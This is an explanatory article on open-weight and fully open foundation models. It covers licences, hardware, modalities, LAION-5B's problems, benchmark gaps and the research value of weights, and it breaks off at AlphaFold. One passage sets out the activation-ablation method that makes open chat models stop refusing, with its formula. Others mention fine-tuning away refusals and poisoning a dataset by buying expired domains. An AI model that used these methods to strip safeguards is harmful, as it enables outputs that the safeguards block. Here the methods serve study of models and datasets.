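# Open foundation models across text, images and other modalities, and the case for and against releasing them

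## What open release means for a foundation model

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model trained on broad data, such as text and pictures from the web, that people can adapt to many tasks. Foundation models power chatbots, image generators, transcription tools and some software for designing proteins. Some developers keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it. Others publish it so that anyone can download, run, study and change it. Companies, scientists and governments disagree about whether developers should publish the most capable models, and they use the word "open" to mean several different things.

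### Weights and tokens

A foundation model is a neural network, a long calculation that turns an input into an output. The network multiplies numbers representing the input by stored numbers, adds up the results, applies a few simple functions, and repeats these steps through dozens of layers. The stored numbers are called weights, or parameters, and they start as random values. During training, the developer's software feeds the network some data, has it predict a missing part (for a language model, usually the next word or piece of a word), measures the error, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. After training on trillions of words, the weights hold what the network has learned.

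Anyone with the weights and a fairly short program that lists the order of the calculations can run the model without the training data or the developer. They can also train it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually costs far less than the original training run and can change how the model behaves or what it can do.

The network only does arithmetic, so any input has to become numbers first. For text, a program called a tokenizer splits the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a table supplies a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers for each one. For images, one common scheme cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Each square holds 768 colour values (16 × 16 × 3), and a learned multiplication turns those into a list of the same length as a token's. Sound works much the same way after software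 cuts the recording into short slices and measures how strong each range of pitch is in each slice. Whisper, OpenAI's downloadable transcription model, takes this measurement every hundredth of a second. For a protein, each amino acid can serve as a token.

Once everything is a sequence of equally long lists, the same layers can process a question and a photograph together. Each kind of data is a modality, and a model that handles more than one is multimodal. Designs differ in how much processing happens before the shared layers. Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer, reproduced by arpecious in *Optime 30B*, describes a language model with a "dedicated perception encoder", a separate network that processes images first. Google's Gemma 4 12B has no such encoder and projects raw audio straight into the token space, according to Spokes Wiki's *Open-weight models*. Many image generators, including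 Stable Diffusion, instead start from random noise and remove it in steps, with the user's text guiding each step. These models also consist of weights, which a developer can publish or keep private.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

The weights of a closed model stay with its developer or approved hosts, and users send requests to it through a service. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though the developer may withhold everything else. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), who helped build the fully open OLMo models, classes Meta's Llama and Muse, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Zhipu's GLM as open-weight. The fully open group is smaller and comes mostly from non-profit and community projects: EleutherAI's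 Pythia, OLMo from the research institute Ai2, Hugging Face's SmolLM, and Marin. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall between the two groups because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of their training data.

News coverage often calls all of these "open source". When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, though, Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here* noted that the company was sharing the weights but not the underlying code and data. This difference matters to anyone who wants to examine a model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. To find out whether a model amplifies the biases in its training data, a researcher has to compare the model with the data. And a high test score means little if the test questions were in the training set, which an outsider can check properly only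 with information about that set.

In their own analysis, Kapoor and colleagues count a foundation model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer publishes nothing else and restricts the model's use. "Open release" in this sense means publishing the weights for download. They call the two-way split between open and closed models "reductive, but useful", since it marks the point at which the developer gives up exclusive control over what happens to the model.

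### Ladders of openness, and what they demand about data

Irene Solaiman, a policy researcher at Hugging Face (the main website for sharing models), proposed a finer scale with six levels in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Nobody outside the developer can use a fully closed system. In a gradual or staged release, the developer widens access step by step. Hosted access lets the public use the model through the developer's site, and API access lets programmers connect their own software to it. Downloadable access gives users the weights. A fully open system adds the remaining components, including training data. At the first four levels, the developer withholds the weights, at least for a time.

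The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It has no levels of openness. A system qualifies if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make this possible, the developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must cover where the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where others can get the parts that are public or for sale. The Initiative lets developers keep the data itself private because they cannot lawfully share some of it, such as medical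 records. Some free-software advocates objected that nobody can properly study or rebuild a model from a description. Lambert is stricter than the Initiative and reserves "open source" for models that come with their data.

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) separates completeness from openness, which the word "open" tends to conflate. Completeness is about which of 17 listed components, from training code to the research paper, a developer publishes. Openness is about the licence on each of them. The framework sorts releases into three classes. Class III, "Open Model", requires the final weights, the architecture and some documentation. Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Class I, "Open Science", adds the datasets, intermediate weights saved during training, and a full research paper. Developers classify their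 own models, and other people can file disputes.

| Scheme and level | What it demands about training data |
|---|---|
| Solaiman, downloadable | Nothing |
| Solaiman, fully open | The data |
| Open Source Initiative | A detailed description and a list of obtainable sources |
| White and colleagues, Class III | A data card: a short summary of what the data contains |
| White and colleagues, Class II | The same data card, plus the data used for testing |
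| White and colleagues, Class I | The datasets, under any licence or none, plus the code that prepared them |

Class I accepts training data under "any licence or none" as a concession. White and colleagues acknowledge that most of the data for the main training run is under copyright, so the developer has no right to license it.

White and colleagues make no exceptions for the other components. If a required one has a restrictive licence, the release is excluded from the framework, however complete it is. The results can look odd. BLOOM, a language model that a large community of researchers built in public in 2022, counts as open on Solaiman's gradient, but White and colleagues call it only "source-available" because its licence forbids certain uses. A model released with a data card but no data can still qualify for Class III if its licence is unrestrictive.

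### The licences in use in 2026

A licence sets out what people who download a model's weights may do with them. White and colleagues cite a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face had no licence. In a lecture, Lambert divides the licences of well-known models into permissive ones and custom ones with added conditions.

Permissive licences let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the model as long as they keep the licence notice. The usual ones are MIT (used by DeepSeek and GLM-5.2) and Apache 2.0 (used by Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4), which were both written for software.

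Revenue-gated licences are free until a company's revenue passes a threshold, and then require a separate agreement. Moonshot AI's recent models show how such terms can tighten. Its Kimi K2 licence of July 2025 added one paragraph to the MIT text. That paragraph, which Willison (2026) quotes in *27th July 2026*, required a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". Stef, in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, a post to the Open Source Initiative's discussion list, reported that some people thought the clause incompatible with open source. For Kimi K3, a year later, Moonshot AI required a separate agreement from any company that resells the model as a cloud service and has revenue above $20 million a year. Interconnected noted that almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above that threshold.

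Use-restricted licences forbid using a model for certain purposes, usually through an acceptable-use policy. Llama has such a policy, and so did the first three generations of Google's Gemma, whose terms also let Google restrict use remotely. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 instead.

The licence for Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, combines several conditions. It bars military and critical-infrastructure uses and requires a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, according to Riley (2026) in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*. It also sets a revenue threshold, but accounts of it differ. Riley puts it at $20 million over twelve months for companies that sell the model as a hosted service, while Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, puts it at $20 million a month across a company's whole business.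 Lambert adds that the conditions extend to the model's outputs, which leaves it unclear whether anyone can safely use those outputs to train another model.

It is uncertain how much these licences bind users. Lambert says that almost nobody complies with the labelling rules and that courts have not tested most of the custom terms. White and colleagues argue that weights are data, whereas the permissive MIT and Apache 2.0 licences cover code, so how far those licences apply to weights is also legally untested.

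### Five properties that set open models apart

Kapoor and colleagues name five ways open models differ from closed ones. The benefits and risks that people attribute to open release follow from these differences.

Releasing a model's weights broadens access to it. A developer can try to limit who gets the weights, but such limits are hard to enforce. In early 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but the weights were circulating publicly within about a week.

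Open models also allow greater customisation. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, compress it or remove parts of it. The developer of a closed model may offer fine-tuning as a service, but on its own terms and usually at a higher price. A hospital can adapt an open model to its own records, but someone else can train away the model's refusals to help with harmful requests. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed models have a similar problem whenever the developer lets customers fine-tune them.

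Users can also run the model on their own machines, so they need not send sensitive data to the developer or any other outside company. This matters most in fields with strict confidentiality rules, such as health care and finance.

A developer cannot take back an open model. It can ask Hugging Face and other sites to stop offering the file, but people who have already downloaded it can keep their copies and share them. The developer of a closed model can withdraw or restrict it if it turns out to have a dangerous flaw.

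Finally, the developer cannot monitor or moderate what people do with the model, though Kapoor and colleagues say this depends on where the model runs. On a private computer nobody else sees the requests, and on rented general-purpose servers the developer sees nothing by default. But a company that hosts particular models knows which ones its customers use, and the developer could arrange some monitoring with that company.

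### What a download demands

Broad access still leaves the practical obstacles of skill and hardware, and for the largest models the hardware is a serious one. The memory a model needs follows from a single multiplication: the number of parameters times the bits that store each one, divided by eight to give bytes. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, a common format for publishing weights, that makes

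816 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 1,632 billion bytes, or about 1.6 terabytes.

Quantisation, which means rounding each weight to a coarser value, shrinks this at some cost in accuracy. At 4 bits each weight can take only 16 different values, and the total falls to

816 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 408 billion bytes, or 408 gigabytes.

A typical laptop has 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has 80, so the 4-bit version needs at least six of them and the 16-bit version at least 21. Kimi K3 is even bigger, with 2.8 trillion parameters in a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison. That is about four and a half bits per parameter, so Moonshot AI had already compressed the model before publishing it.

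Muse Spark Open uses only 42 billion of its 816 billion parameters to produce each token, which makes it faster but does not reduce the memory it needs. The next token may use a different 42 billion, so all 816 billion have to stay loaded, as Owen (2026) notes in *What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers*. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the model running on two Apple Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each. The 16-bit version would not fit on them, so the demonstration must have used a compressed copy. Each machine can read 1.2 terabytes from memory per second. At 4 bits each, 42 billion parameters take up 21 gigabytes, which limits one machine to about 57 tokens a second. If every token needed all 816 billion, the limit would be about three.

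People without such machines can rent the model from a hosting company, and Meta lists several. Their data then goes to someone else's server again, though they can choose whose. They can also use a smaller model, such as Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026 under an Apache 2.0 licence. It has 30 billion parameters, and Hugging Face (2026) recommends it for local use. *Muse Glimmer NVFP4*, a compressed version, cuts the weights from 52 gibibytes to 18, which fits on one high-end gaming graphics card. It runs about 2.7 times as fast on a small desktop machine, but its makers had not finished testing how much accuracy it loses.

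## The aim of open models for text, images, sound and science

The debate over open release is mostly about models that generate text and code, but several groups have long wanted downloadable models that can also interpret images, generate images and speech, or analyze genomes. Volunteers built the first ones. Public institutes and large companies now do most of the development, and they vary considerably in how much they publish.

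### EleutherAI, LAION and Stable Diffusion

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, only through its own service. A month later volunteers formed EleutherAI on the chat platform Discord to build a version that anyone could download. They began with the training data, and in December 2020 they published the Pile, an 886-gigabyte collection of text. By February 2022 they had released models with up to 20 billion parameters. These were far smaller than GPT-3, but two were the largest downloadable GPT-3-style models when they came out.

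Open image models developed in a similar way. In January 2021 OpenAI announced DALL-E, which draws pictures from written descriptions, and kept it private. But it published the weights of CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture. Katherine Crowson of EleutherAI and the artist Ryan Murdock found that CLIP could steer an existing image generator. Their program changed a picture step by step to raise its score for the user's description. Crowson shared the method in notebooks that people could run for free without special equipment.

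OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures that it never released. To replace them, LAION, a German non-profit founded in 2021, published a collection of the same size that year and LAION-5B, which is more than 14 times larger, in March 2022. Helmholtz's *Jenia Jitsev*, a profile of LAION's scientific director, describes his goal as open foundation models that others can reproduce, with clear information about the data behind them. The models he and his team built at LAION have been downloaded more than 100 million times. LAION also joined research institutes in an open letter, listed in its *Notes*, urging the European Parliament to protect open-source AI.

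In August 2022 the London start-up Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which it had developed with researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway and trained on parts of the LAION-5B dataset. Anyone could download the model and run it on a good home graphics card, whereas OpenAI was then offering DALL-E 2 by invitation. Stable Diffusion could run on such hardware because it removes noise from a compressed version of a picture, which a separate network then expands to full size. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the compressed version has 16,384 values (64 × 64 × 4), 48 times fewer than the 786,432 colour values (512 × 512 × 3) in the full picture. The licence banned a list of harmful uses, but some people soon used the model to make abusive images.

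### OMAI, Molmo and Apertus

The largest public project to build fully open models in several modalities is Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Nvidia funded it in August 2025, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from Nvidia. Ai2 leads the work with four universities. They plan to train multimodal language models on scientific data and literature, because universities can no longer afford to build powerful models. NSF named new materials and protein function prediction as early applications. By May 2026 the project had its own cluster of Nvidia chips, according to Ai2's *Open by design* (2026).

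OMAI's best-known multimodal result is Molmo 2, released in December 2025. It takes in text, images and video and produces text, and it can point to an object in a picture or track one through a video. Its 8-billion-parameter version beat the original 72-billion-parameter Molmo on key benchmarks. Ai2 released nine new datasets with it, covering tasks such as detailed video captions and questions about several images at once. The other releases listed in Ai2's *NSF OMAI* up to March 2026 are language models, coding and research agents, and a better method of pointing. They do not yet include a model for materials or proteins.

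Ai2 describes Molmo 2 as having open weights, training data and training code, but that is only partly true of the 8-billion-parameter version, which Ai2 built on Alibaba's Qwen 3. Alibaba has not published Qwen 3's training data. Ai2 also offers a version built on its own Olmo, whose text data anyone can inspect.

Switzerland also has a national project, Apertus. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025, followed by version 1.5 in July 2026. The first release came in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters and was trained on text in more than 1,800 languages. To comply with European copyright law, its developers left out websites that had opted out of AI training. It performed well below the best closed models. In the introduction to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology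 officer, credits the Swiss consortium with releasing everything: weights, data and training code. Few of the better-known models are released as fully. Mozilla examined 16 notable open models in August 2026 and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

### The Chinese laboratories, Meta and Amazon

The most capable open-weight models come from companies, mostly Chinese ones. At its launch in July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is the same size but had much more reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents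 it as advancing "the frontier of open intelligence". Moonshot AI offered the model to customers through its own service from 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba and Xiaomi have competing models. Lambert estimated in October that, without two new American releases, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have outranked the best Western one.

Those two were Beam, from the start-up Reflection, and Muse Spark Open, which Meta released on 15 October 2026. Meta says it wants everyone to be free to run advanced models anywhere, "including at home". Muse Spark Open accepts images as well as text. In one of Meta's demonstrations, it reviewed video footage frame by frame on a desktop and cropped the strongest moments for a phone screen.

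A downloaded model comes without the filters a company can place around its own service, so Meta gave this version extra safety training. Lambert thinks Meta started from Muse Spark 1.2, although 1.3 was already out, and that the safety training lowered the model's score on a general capability index by about one point. Meta had announced a stronger family, Muse Wonder, a few days earlier and kept it closed.

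Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, which it remained for about six weeks. On 1 December Amazon (2026) released its first open-weight model, Ergo, and said customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and handles only text, according to TrustList's *Ergo*.

### What people can download in each modality

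**Text.** Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model at the start of December 2026, but Moonshot does not publish its training data. Olmo 3 and Apertus do come with their training data, but they are much weaker. Some developers of open text models have begun to keep their largest ones closed. Alibaba became known for its open releases, but Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus are available only through a service, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

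**Image understanding.** TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as multimodal, which makes it the strongest general open model that accepts images. But general rankings mostly test coding, science and office work, so its lead in them does not show that it is best at understanding images. Molmo 2 is the main choice for researchers who also want the training images and captions.

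**Image generation.** The leading models for generating pictures, video and sound change every few months, so the dates of these releases matter. Black Forest Labs, a company founded by several of Stable Diffusion's developers, published FLUX.2 dev for non-commercial use in November 2025 and offered a stronger version only through its own service. Alibaba released Qwen-Image under a permissive licence in August 2025. Neither company has released its training pictures. Meta's Chameleon model could both interpret and generate pictures, but Meta disabled image generation in the weights it published in 2024.

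**Video.** Alibaba published the weights of its video generators Wan 2.1 and 2.2 in 2025, but that September it offered Wan 2.5, which adds sound, only through its service. By contrast, the Israeli company Lightricks published the weights of LTX-2, which generates video and matching sound together, in January 2026. Lightricks licenses training footage from stock libraries such as Getty Images, and a licence to train on footage does not include the right to redistribute it.

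Developers are more willing to release models that transcribe speech than models that imitate voices. OpenAI released the weights of its transcription model Whisper in 2022, but not the 680,000 hours of audio it was trained on. Meta announced the speech generator Voicebox in 2023 but withheld it because of the risk of misuse. Microsoft released the speech generator VibeVoice in August 2025 and took its code down within weeks after finding that people were using it in unintended ways, but copies stayed online. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, released with open weights in September 2025, takes in text, images, sound and video and replies in text or speech.

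ACE-Step, an open-weight music model released in 2025, writes whole songs. For Stable Audio Open, a 2024 model that makes short sounds, Stability AI tried using data with clearer permissions, about 486,000 recordings that their makers had released under Creative Commons licences. The collection is small compared with a commercial music catalogue, and the model is much better at sound effects than at songs.

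Robotics models take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements for a robot's motors. The start-up Physical Intelligence published the weights of two of its models, π0 and π0.5, in 2025, and Nvidia publishes its GR00T models for humanoid robots. Google keeps its Gemini Robotics models closed. Much of the data is open because laboratories have pooled it. In 2023, researchers at 21 institutions combined more than a million recorded robot movements, from 22 types of robot, in a collection called Open X-Embodiment. Physical Intelligence also trained on about 10,000 hours of recordings, mostly its own, and has not released most of them.

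Scientific models often have the most open data, because public institutions paid for much of it. The Protein Data Bank, a free archive of protein structures, supplied most of the training data for Boltz-2, a 2025 model that predicts how proteins and drug molecules fit together. Its makers at MIT and the company Recursion published it under a permissive licence. Evo 2, a model of DNA, comes with its data and code. Google DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast on the European weather centre's public records and published the weights. In materials science, Meta released more than 100 million simulated results in 2024, along with the models it trained on them.

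Even in science, some developers limit what they release. EvolutionaryScale built its protein model ESM3 in three sizes in 2024 and published only the smallest. Google DeepMind gives the weights of AlphaFold 3, another structure predictor, to academic researchers who apply for them.

### LAION-5B and the difficulty of publishing pictures

Publishing training data causes problems in any modality. The Pile included subtitles from more than 170,000 YouTube videos, which drew accusations of theft, and in 2025 EleutherAI replaced it with a text collection whose licences all permit training. No replacement on that scale exists for captioned pictures from the web. Pictures also take up far more space than text. At 40 kilobytes each, the pictures in LAION-5B would fill about 234 terabytes, some 260 times the size of the Pile. They show identifiable people, a photographer or an agency owns the copyright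 in many of them, and some images are illegal even to possess.

LAION got round the size and much of the copyright problem by not distributing any pictures. LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion web addresses, each with the caption that its web page gave for the picture. To build it, LAION's volunteers went through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and collected more than 50 billion pictures with captions. They then used CLIP to turn each picture into a list of numbers, *a*, and each caption into another, *b*, and calculated how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

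similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The score is 1 for a perfect match and around 0 for an unrelated pair. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and dropped about nine-tenths of the total. It added an automatic estimate of how likely each picture was to be unsafe and warned users that nobody had checked the collection by hand.

LAION-5B provides links to pictures, so anyone who wanted to train on it had to download the pictures from their original sites. A list of links is easy to share, but the pictures can change. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker could replace pictures in an earlier LAION dataset by buying expired web domains that had hosted them. Controlling 0.01% of that dataset would have cost about $60.

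In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. He could not lawfully look through the pictures, so he used LAION's safety estimates to pick out suspicious entries and had software compare them with databases of known abuse images. He then searched for entries that CLIP placed close to the confirmed ones. This produced 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008. Only about one entry in 1.8 million was suspect, but anyone who had downloaded the whole collection probably held hundreds or thousands of illegal images.

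LAION took the dataset offline at once. It worked with the Stanford researchers and with two organisations that keep lists of known abuse images, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, which has about 5.5 billion entries and leaves out 2,236 links that matched the organisations' lists. A stricter version also leaves out most other sexual content.

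People who favour open data point out that Thiel could do this work only because LAION had published the list. Companies that collect web pictures and keep them private may hold the same material, and outsiders cannot check. Critics reply that LAION should never have published an unchecked collection. By the time of the report, the list had been public for 21 months, many people had copies, and developers had trained Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless someone had added safety measures.

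Publishing the dataset led to the discovery and to a cleaner version. But LAION could have asked the child-protection organisations to check the links before release, and the later repair didn't change older copies or models already trained. The episode also made secrecy more attractive, because publishing image data invites an inspection that developers avoid by publishing only weights. Copyright is another reason for secrecy, although LAION won an early case in September 2024, when a Hamburg court rejected a photographer's claim under a German exception for scientific research. A company that trains a commercial product can't count on that exception.

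### How far open models trail closed ones

According to published estimates, the best open models are as capable as the best closed models were two to ten months earlier. These estimates mostly cover text, code and reasoning, and much of the spread comes from differences in method.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that places models from different years on one scale. For each open model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, since the delay grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B started out 71 days behind and DeepSeek-R1 started out 130 days behind.

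Epoch AI instead averaged the delay over time, which includes the waiting between releases. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated its index on many random resamples of the test results and counted the open model as level if that model scored higher in at least 5% of them. Under this test, which is generous to open models, the average delay was four months. The delay rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's main score to be strictly higher. Under the generous test, the average delay from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

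Mozilla reached a similar figure, about 4.4 months, from the evaluator METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person. The tasks that closed models manage half the time double in length about every 5.5 months, so a delay of 4.4 months means that they are

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as those open models manage.

Estimates of how far open models lag are larger when they rely on private tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a delay of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models across nine benchmarks, two of which had questions that developers could not have seen. That figure is for one Chinese model and is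 not an average for open models.

The same pattern appeared when Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index, the most widely quoted one, in October. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on the old version and Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 58. On the new version, 60% of which uses private questions or answers, Kimi scored 46 and Opus still scored 58. The gap between the two models had grown from three points to 12 within a week.

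Epoch AI suggests that open developers tune their models harder for public tests. That is plausible, but the new index also covers different subjects. One addition, Terminal-Bench-Science, has the model carry out research tasks on a computer and counts for 15% of the total. Results that Amazon published for an early version of it, along with three other tests, show why this matters:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
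|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (office work) | 73.3 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (research) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
| FMR-Bench (Amazon's private coding tasks) | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 80.8 |

Kimi trails Opus by 25.5 points on the research tasks. If the difference is similar in the new index, that test alone accounts for nearly four of the 12 points, whether or not anyone tuned for public tests. The two coding results fit Epoch AI's explanation better, because Kimi is ahead of Opus on DeepSWE but almost 27 points behind on Amazon's private set. Ergo's lead over Kimi on that set deserves some caution, because the tasks come from Amazon's own businesses.

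The delay also depends on the kind of work. Mozilla finds that open models match or beat closed ones at building web pages. On professional tasks graded by experts, Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means the graders would prefer its answer about 63% of the time. Open models are even further behind at finding several facts scattered through a very long document, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89%. In cybersecurity, the delay is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

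All of these figures compare open models with closed models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI notes that leading laboratories do not always release their most capable models, so these estimates understate how far open models are behind the best that exist.

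## The case from science and innovation

An open model that trails the best closed ones by several months can still be more useful to scientists, because they can examine its inner workings. LAION's *An Open Letter to the European Parliament*, written while the EU was drafting its AI Act, argues that open data, models and code let researchers and public authorities audit a system, find its risks and prepare countermeasures. Ai2 built its OLMo models around a stricter version of this idea. It treats language models as something science has to explain, and thinks nobody can explain one properly without seeing its training data.

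Other supporters focus on the pace of progress. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, pointed out that DeepSeek had built on published research and free tools, including Meta's, and that everyone else could now build on DeepSeek's work. Lambert calls open source "the foundation of education and scientific progress" and worries that American laboratories are losing influence over research by closing their models. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument to much more capable future systems, because openness would let more people work on making them safe.

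Advocates of open release commonly claim that discoveries build on one another. Only the developer of a closed model, and people the developer gives access to, can study its workings in depth. Thousands of people can put an open model to uses its developer never thought of.

### What researchers can do with the weights

As text passes through a model, each layer turns it into new lists of numbers, called activations. A paid service normally returns only the final output. Someone with the weights can record the activations at every layer, change them partway through and let the calculation continue.

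In one common experiment, the researcher gives the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, then averages the activations at a chosen layer over each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, which the researcher scales to length 1 and calls *v*. To remove whatever part of an activation *h* lies along that direction, the researcher replaces it with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

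and looks at what the model now writes. Andy Arditi and colleagues did this to 13 open chat models in 2024, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. Recording the activations would only have shown that they differ between the two kinds of request. Changing them showed that the direction helps to cause the refusals. (The same experiment gives anyone a cheap way to strip out a safeguard.)

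*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about AI models, which software extracted from papers accepted by a leading machine-learning conference in 2024 and 2025. Most of the findings that came from changing a model's internals were about open models. But studies of open models, like those of closed models, relied mainly on correlations, so many researchers don't run the stronger experiments that open models allow.

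Weights also let researchers repeat an experiment years later. A company can update or retire the model behind its service, but a downloaded file stays the same. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, identified the models used in 74,029 papers on language technology and looked up when the providers had retired them. Of the papers that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 71.6% used at least one version that its provider had since marked for retirement, and 34.3% used one that its provider had shut down by June 2026. In 1,348 papers, every closed model used from these companies had been shut down. Even with the weights, an exact repeat needs the same prompts, settings and random numbers, and rounding differences between chips can still change some words in the output.

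Researchers can retrain an open model for data its developer neglected. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A cheaper method called LoRA freezes the weights and learns a small correction to each table of them. For a table *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA might learn a tall table *B* (4,096 × 16) and a wide one *A* (16 × 4,096), and use *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. That means training

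2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072

numbers where full fine-tuning would train 16.8 million, or less than 1% as many.

Image models often need retraining to work with pictures from scientific instruments, which look very different from those on the web. Meta's Segment Anything outlines objects in ordinary photographs. Anwai Archit and colleagues retrained it on microscope images, and in 2025 published versions that outline cells and the structures inside them. Language models have an additional problem with neglected languages, because the tokenizer splits words into many fragments that the model must process. With the weights, researchers can add tokens for the language, give each one a new list of numbers to represent it, and train the model on local text. Yiming Cui and colleagues did this for Chinese in 2023, adding about 20,000 tokens to Meta's first LLaMA model. The fine-tuning services that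 closed developers sell generally do not change the tokenizer.

A hospital can fine-tune an open model on patient notes without sending them to anyone. Closed providers will sign contracts promising not to keep or train on a customer's data, and some hospitals accept that, but at others, the rules forbid it or patients object. Even when the hospital runs the model locally, the model can memorise the notes it was trained on, so the hospital may be unable to share the fine-tuned model with other researchers.

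### What also needs the training data

Kapoor and colleagues stress that weights are enough for only some kinds of science. Weights generally let a researcher find out how a model behaves and which internal steps produce that behaviour, but finding out why the model learned it usually requires the training data.

| Research task | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Find and change the activations behind a behaviour | Weights |
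| Repeat a published experiment on a model | Weights, plus the original prompts and settings |
| Adapt a model to a new language or instrument | Weights, plus the researcher's own data |
| Check properly whether test questions were in the training set | Training data |
| Trace an answer to documents the model learned from | Training data |
| Find out when and why a model picked up a behaviour | Training data, training code and weights saved along the way |

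EleutherAI's Pythia models show what the last row makes possible. EleutherAI published the training text in the exact order the models read it, along with 154 saved copies of each model from different points in training. Stella Biderman and colleagues took a copy from late in training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and finished training the model on the edited version. The model then showed less gender bias in tests. Anyone can download the weights of Llama, Qwen or Kimi, but nobody outside the companies that made them could run this experiment on those models.

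### AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and the rebuilt versions

Google DeepMind released one version of its protein model openly and held back the next, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two approaches. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the amino acid sequence.

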